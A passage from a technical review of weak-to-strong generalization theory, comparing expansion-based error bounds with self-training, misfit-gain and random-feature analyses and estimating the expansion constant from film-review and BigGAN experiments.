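The estimate of c has errors in both directions. Any neighbours the generator misses make it too low. A wrongly labelled review counts as reached only if the student gets its one rewritten version right, even though another paraphrase might have linked it to the set.

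The experiment's value of c is too high for the whole model class, because the theorem's c is a minimum over all available students and the experiment covers only five. Finding the true minimum appears intractable. The five students were also similar, since any two shared at least three quarters of their training reviews. Even among students trained this way, a sixth student would have a one in six chance of a lower ratio than all five. The overestimate matters less for bounding the errors of the five themselves, because the proof for a given student uses only the expansion of that student's own set.

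Theorem D.1 limits how far an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true value for any student in the class. Let n₁ be the number of wrongly labelled reviews in the sample, n₂ the number of correctly labelled ones and n their total. Let q be the smallest share of the correctly labelled reviews that any of the sets contains, and let g = n₂q/n₁. With 95% confidence, the estimate exceeds the true value by at most

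4(4 + √g) · √[(d · ln(5.44n/d) + ln 160)/(n₁q²)].

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the student class can label in every possible way. The SentenceBERT embeddings in this experiment have 768 dimensions, so d is 769 for a linear classifier.

For the negative class, n₁ is about 110 and n₂ is about 890. Even with q at its most favourable value of 1, the margin is about 100. For the positive class, where n₁ is about 165 and n₂ is about 335, the margin is about 53. Since c lies between 0 and 1, the theorem is vacuous at these sample sizes. Reducing the margin to 0.1 for the negative class would take about a billion wrongly labelled reviews.

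Part of this is due to a slip in the last step of the proof, which drops a factor of g from the denominator under the square root. The stated theorem is still valid when g is at least 1, as it is here, but it is looser than necessary. Restoring the factor gives margins of about 36 and 37 and reduces the required number of wrongly labelled reviews to about 110 million.

The theorem must hold for every linear classifier at once, so it allows for much more sampling error than we would expect for a single student fixed before the test. For such a student, we estimate with 95% confidence that c is uncertain by about 0.07 for negative reviews and 0.10 for positive ones. The bound for negative reviews could then be from 3% to 7%, well below the supervisor's error. For positive reviews it could be from 30% to 44%, a range that includes the supervisor's error of 33%. If we ignore inconsistency, the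 experiment supports a guaranteed improvement in the negative class, but it doesn't show whether the true bound for the positive class is above or below α.

### Evidence from generated images

Wei and colleagues tested within-class expansion on pictures generated by BigGAN. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds and trucks. It misclassified 6.26% of new pictures. For each of 200 other pictures per class, they then searched the generator's possible outputs for a similar picture that the classifier got wrong.

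For 20% of the pictures, a search found a misclassified neighbour within a Euclidean distance of 19.8, measured on pixel values. The classifier's mistakes make up 6.26% of the distribution and their neighbourhood about 20%, so the set of mistakes expands by a factor of about 3.2. The search may have missed some neighbours, so the factor at this distance could be higher.

This is just above the factor of 3 that Theorem 4.3 needs. If it held for every subset of the mistakes in every class, and the classes did not overlap, the bound would be 5.7%, which closes only 9% of the gap. A class overlap of 0.2% would remove even that improvement. Wei and colleagues did not test other sets or measure the overlap. They judged by eye that the neighbours were very similar to the original pictures.

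The result also depends on the chosen distance. Wei and colleagues describe theirs as an average change of 0.024 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but that number seems to be the squared distance divided by the number of pixels. We calculate a root-mean-square change of about 0.09 in each colour value, so the neighbourhoods are wider than the description implies.

They then used the classifier to supervise a student trained with a consistency penalty on 10,000 new pictures per class. The student's error was 4.31%, so it closed 31% of the gap. It also correctly classified 67% of the misclassified neighbours found in the search, excluding those almost identical to their starting picture. It did so more often for neighbours closer to the starting picture.

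We would expect this pattern if correct labels spread between neighbours. But a mistake close to a correctly classified picture is also likely to be near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change to the classifier can correct it. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The 67% also does not estimate the correction rate on ordinary mistakes, because the search was designed to find mistakes near other pictures.

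### Later work on language models

No one seems to have published a measured value of c for a language-model student in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead used the theory to interpret their results or measured related quantities.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* cites both of Lang and colleagues' theorems to explain why its students beat their supervisors. Without a value for c, we cannot tell whether the bounds were below the supervisors' errors.

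Shin and colleagues estimate their overlap density without true labels. Their method treats examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as containing only the hard pattern. It counts any other example as overlapping if its representation is closely aligned with that of at least one hard-only example. The density is similar to a count of neighbours, but it measures the share of examples that have a hard-only neighbour, whereas the c in the bound depends on how many hard-only examples have an overlapping neighbour. If all the overlapping examples are close to the same hard-only example, the density can be high while c is near zero.

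Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision*, studied a student and supervisor that share a language model. The supervisor's prompt includes solved examples, while the student is given only the question and learns from the supervisor's predictions through a small set of added weights. With Llama 3, 16 solved examples and 100 unlabelled questions per task, the best version of the student scored between 2.6 and 11.9 points higher than ordinary prompting with solved examples. Jukić and Šnajder attribute part of the improvement to local consistency correcting wrong labels, which is the mechanism in the expansion theorems. They do not report an expansion factor, so their results cannot be compared with a bound.

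Measuring c is harder when the supervisor is a language model. Lang and colleagues knew which word to insert to make the word rule's label correct. With a language model, they would have to paraphrase each question it got wrong until it answered a paraphrase correctly. If it answered one paraphrase in 50 correctly, they would need about 50 per question on average. This is feasible on a benchmark with known answers. They could also run the student on the same paraphrases and measure how often its answer changes, to estimate the consistency term missing from the film-review experiment.

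## How error scales in theories without expansion

The expansion theorems hold for every distribution that expands and every student that treats neighbours alike, so they describe only the worst case. Theories that assume more about the data or the student can predict the student's error more precisely. We compare three such theories with the expansion bounds. Only the first measures error as those bounds do, by counting wrong labels.

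### Gaussian clouds

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou et al., 2021) studies two equally common classes whose examples form round clouds of the same shape, Gaussian or similar. The best possible classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Supervisor and student are both linear classifiers. If the supervisor's error is below a certain constant, self-training on roughly d/ε² unlabelled examples in d dimensions brings the student's error to within any chosen ε of the best possible error.

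On the same kind of data, the bound in Theorem 4.3 of Wei and colleagues includes a fixed fraction of the supervisor's error, α. With their value of C = 6 for Gaussian clouds, the bound is 0.4α + 2.4μ. Moving the clouds further apart removes the overlap term, 2.4μ, but not the 0.4α.

Frei and colleagues' student doesn't learn from one fixed set of weak labels. It starts as a copy of the supervisor and repeats three steps:

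1. Label a new batch of examples with the current classifier.
2. Adjust the classifier to reduce a loss that is lower for examples further from the boundary.
3. Rescale the weights to length one, so that the loss cannot fall merely because the weights grow.

The labels always agree with the current classifier, so the loss depends only on how far the examples are from the boundary. For a linear classifier, an example is inconsistent exactly when it lies within the permitted radius of the boundary. We can therefore read the loss as a smooth version of the inconsistent share ρ. The supervisor matters only as a starting point, as in the bounds that use α only as an entry condition.

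The proof compares the effects of correctly and wrongly labelled examples on each update. Together, the correct labels turn the boundary towards the best one, while the wrong labels may turn it away. If few enough labels are wrong, the net effect of every update is to turn the boundary towards the best one.

The limit on the supervisor's error is strict here. For Gaussian clouds, we calculate from the published formula that the error may be at most 0.16%. With centres six standard deviations apart, even the best possible classifier has an error of 0.13%, so the theorem covers only nearly perfect supervisors. Theorem 4.3 allows much higher error, up to the 17% found earlier for the basic radius. For three times that radius, *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (2023) puts the limit at 33%.

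The strict limit probably comes from the proof rather than from self-training, because a simpler student can learn from poor supervisors. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) analyses a student that flips the sign of every example the supervisor labels negative and then averages all the examples. The student's boundary is perpendicular to this average.

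With unlimited unlabelled data, we can calculate this student's error exactly. Let u be the best direction and v the supervisor's, both of length one, and let D be the distance from each centre to the midpoint in standard deviations. The average is

(1 − 2α)D·u + 2φ(z)·v,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share α in one tail. If D = 3 and α = 10%, then z = 1.28 and the average is 2.4u + 0.35v. The supervisor's direction was 65° away from the best one, but the student's is only 7° away.

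The next table compares this student's error with the lowest bound that Theorem 4.3 gives across all neighbourhood radii. The centres are again six standard deviations apart.

| Supervisor's error | Student's error after one round | Lowest bound from Theorem 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| 20% | 0.19% | 17.4% |
| 40% | 2.5% | does not apply |

Only part of the difference comes from the α term. At a supervisor error of 10%, our count of shared mistakes, which has no α term, still gives a bound of 2.4%. The rest arises because the calculation assumes that the averaging student has only a direction to learn and that the clouds are symmetric, so the supervisor's mistakes largely cancel. An expansion theorem must hold for clouds of any shape and for students whose mistakes fall wherever they do the most harm.

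Even for Gaussian clouds, self-training may not be the best method. Frei and colleagues note that clustering can find the two clouds from about d/ε unlabelled examples without a supervisor.

### Gain measured by disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider students that predict a number, such as a score for how positive a review is. They measure error by squared loss, the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Let A be the supervisor's squared error, M the student's squared error, and E the misfit, which is the squared difference between student and supervisor. Their theorem states that

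M ≤ A − E.

The student thus improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. This looks like the opposite of the correction bounds, where a higher disagreement rate raises the bound on the student's error.

The theorem assumes that the student's available functions include the true function and form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also available. The functions computed by a linear layer on top of a fixed representation form such a set. The theorem also assumes that the student is the available function that fits the weak labels best. It makes no assumption about neighbourhoods or the supervisor.

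To see how these assumptions replace expansion, we can write the student's error as

M = A + E − 2S,

where S is the average of (supervisor − student) × (supervisor − truth). This product is positive where the student and the truth lie on the same side of the supervisor's prediction. Since the set is convex, a small step from the student towards the truth gives another available function. That function cannot fit the weak labels better than the student does, which is possible only if S ≥ E. Substituting this into the formula gives the theorem.

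The accounting rule, m = e + α − 2αr, is the same formula for labels written as 0 and 1. The three squared differences become the rates m, α and e, and S becomes αr, the share of examples that the student corrects. The inequality S ≥ E then becomes αr ≥ e. Corrections cannot outnumber disagreements, so this holds only if every disagreement is a correction.

Convexity cannot guarantee this for classifiers, because the average of two classifiers may output 0.5, which is not a label. Expansion gives the weaker guarantee that r ≥ cv, so some disagreements may be new mistakes. If none are, the two theories give the same result. In the example that attains the bound of Lang and colleagues, the best-fitting student makes no new mistakes, and its error is exactly α − e.

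A student that gives every review in a group the same score shows how much the choice of loss matters. Suppose all the reviews are positive, so the true score is 1, and the supervisor labels each one 0 or 1. The best-fitting score is the average of these weak labels.

| | Supervisor wrong on 20% | Supervisor wrong on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Student's score for every review | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Supervisor's squared error, A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
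| Misfit, E | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Student's squared error, M | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Student's classification error | 0% | 100% |

The student's squared error is exactly A − E in both columns and is always below the supervisor's. But if we label scores above 0.5 as positive, the student gets every review right in the first column and every review wrong in the second. A reduction in squared error can therefore come with a large loss of accuracy.

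Squared error gives an upper limit on classification error. A score on the wrong side of 0.5 differs from the true label by at least 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.25, and the classification error is therefore at most 4M. For a supervisor that gives labels of 0 or 1, the misfit theorem guarantees an improvement in accuracy only if E is above 3α/4. In the first column, the upper limit on classification error is 16%, although the student makes no mistakes.

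*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, by Abhijeet Mulgund and Chirag Pabbaraju, extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the task. The student's cross-entropy with the truth is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the KL divergence from student to supervisor.

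This guarantee requires the student to minimise the divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, with its own probabilities first. That divergence is infinite if the student gives any positive probability to a label that the supervisor gives zero probability. The theorem therefore applies only to supervisors that output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the word rule.

Standard classification layers do not form a convex set either. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k such layers, which adds an error term of order 1/√k. In their experiments, students with k = 100 had a lower loss than their supervisors on all four language datasets, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute this mainly to the fact that none of the student's available functions matches the truth exactly. When they replaced the truth with the predictions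 of the best student trained on true labels, misfit and gain were much closer. They also state that the theory does not guarantee a link between misfit and accuracy.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the requirement of a convex set and relate the expected gain to the expected misfit. For squared loss, they find that a larger student can help meet a sufficient condition for improvement.

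Under any version of the theorem, a student that can represent the supervisor exactly may copy it, in which case the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. The expansion theorems likewise guarantee nothing for the bag-of-words student.

### Random-feature networks

A random-feature network has two layers, the first of which keeps its random starting weights while training changes the second. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use a narrow network of this kind as the supervisor and a much wider one as the student. They measure squared error on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

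In the linear networks studied, the student's error falls in proportion to the square of the supervisor's error. In ReLU networks, it falls at least as fast as the supervisor's error to the power 1.49, if the random features behave like Gaussian ones. Ignoring constants, a supervisor error of 1% would give a student error of about 0.01% in the linear case and at most about 0.1% in the ReLU case.

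The student improves on the supervisor only because training stops early. It learns the simple parts of the supervisor's function first and the supervisor's errors later. If training continued without limit, an infinitely wide student would reproduce the supervisor exactly.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove a lower limit:

M ≥ ¾A².

We can derive the same limit geometrically by treating each function as a point, with squared error as the squared distance between points.

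1. The supervisor is the closest point to the truth that its features allow. Since the truth is at distance 1 from zero, the supervisor's squared distance from zero is 1 − A.
2. Training starts from zero and builds up each component of the supervisor's function gradually. Whenever training stops, the student has between none and all of each component.
3. The student therefore lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the supervisor.
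4. The squared distance from the truth to the nearest point of this ball is ½(1 + A − √(1 + 2A − 3A²)). This is at least ¾A², with equality at A = 2/3.

If the supervisor's squared error is 10%, the student's must be at least 0.9%, and if the supervisor's is 90%, the student's must be at least 65%. The second step does not depend on which features the student has, so better features cannot bring the error below this limit. Medvedev and colleagues likewise conclude that a student with pretrained features cannot reach a small error if its supervisor is only slightly better than chance.

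### When the improvement is quadratic

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) raised the exponent for ReLU networks from 1.49 to 2 under certain conditions. It uses approximate error formulas that become exact for large networks if the features behave like Gaussian ones. In these formulas, the student's error is at least A² for any activation, target or stopping time.

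The target function can be written as a sum of spherical harmonics, components of increasing degree that play a similar role to the frequencies in a sound. The student learns low degrees first. The improvement is quadratic if the target has only one degree, the supervisor is wide enough to learn it, and training stops at the right time.

Suppose the inputs have d dimensions, the target has degree two and the supervisor has d⁵ neurons. The supervisor's error is then of order 1/d³, and the student's error depends on when training stops:

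| Student stops after learning | Student's error | Power of the supervisor's error |
|---|---|---|
| Degree two | of order 1/d⁶ | 2 |
| Degree four | of order 1/d⁵ | 5/3 |
| Degree six | of order 1/d³ | 1 (no improvement in order) |

Suppose the target also has a small degree-four part, with a squared size of order 1/d⁵. If the student stops after degree two, it misses this part, which adds an error of order 1/d⁵. If it continues to degree four, it copies more of the supervisor's errors, which adds about as much. No stopping time gives a better power than 5/3, although each part alone would allow a quadratic improvement.

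The gain can be smaller still if the supervisor is too narrow. With d³ neurons, it cannot learn the degree-four part of a target. If that part has a squared size of order 1/d, both supervisor and student have errors of that order, and the student can improve only by a constant factor. But if the supervisor can learn every part of the target, Oliveira and Paquette show that a suitable stopping time always gives the student an error of lower order than the supervisor's.

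At best, the expansion bound is 2α²/(1 − α), which is also quadratic, but it is only an upper bound, and our tighter count lowers it to zero when the classes do not overlap. The quadratic limit for random features is a lower bound, so a better proof could not remove it.

These results use different losses, so they do not conflict. In the first column of the film-review table, the student's squared error is 0.04, the square of the supervisor's error of 0.20, yet its classification error is zero. A lower bound on squared error means that the scores cannot all be close to the truth, but they may still all be on the correct side of 0.5.

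A student can learn to classify well even from a supervisor close to chance. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs and a supervisor whose labels become nearly indistinguishable from random guesses as the problem grows. Depending on the setting, the student either generalises or also does no better than random guessing.

### Whether expansion alone could guarantee more

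None of these theories shows how strong an expansion theorem's guarantee could be. The random-feature limit comes from squared loss and how the student trains, and does not involve neighbourhoods. Proving a limit on what expansion can guarantee would require data that expand by a given factor and a student that meets a theorem's conditions but still has a high classification error.

We found no published lower bound of this kind. The papers by Wei and colleagues and by Lang and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the student's error. Our arrangements of reviews partly fill this gap, because the error of their consistent students exactly equals the tight form of Lang and colleagues' bound.

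For within-class expansion with C above 3, the best possible error bound is unknown only when the classes overlap. In that case, our counting argument shows that the error of the student in Theorem 4.3 is at most 2Cμ/(C − 3). We know of no example that reaches this bound, so a better proof might lower it.
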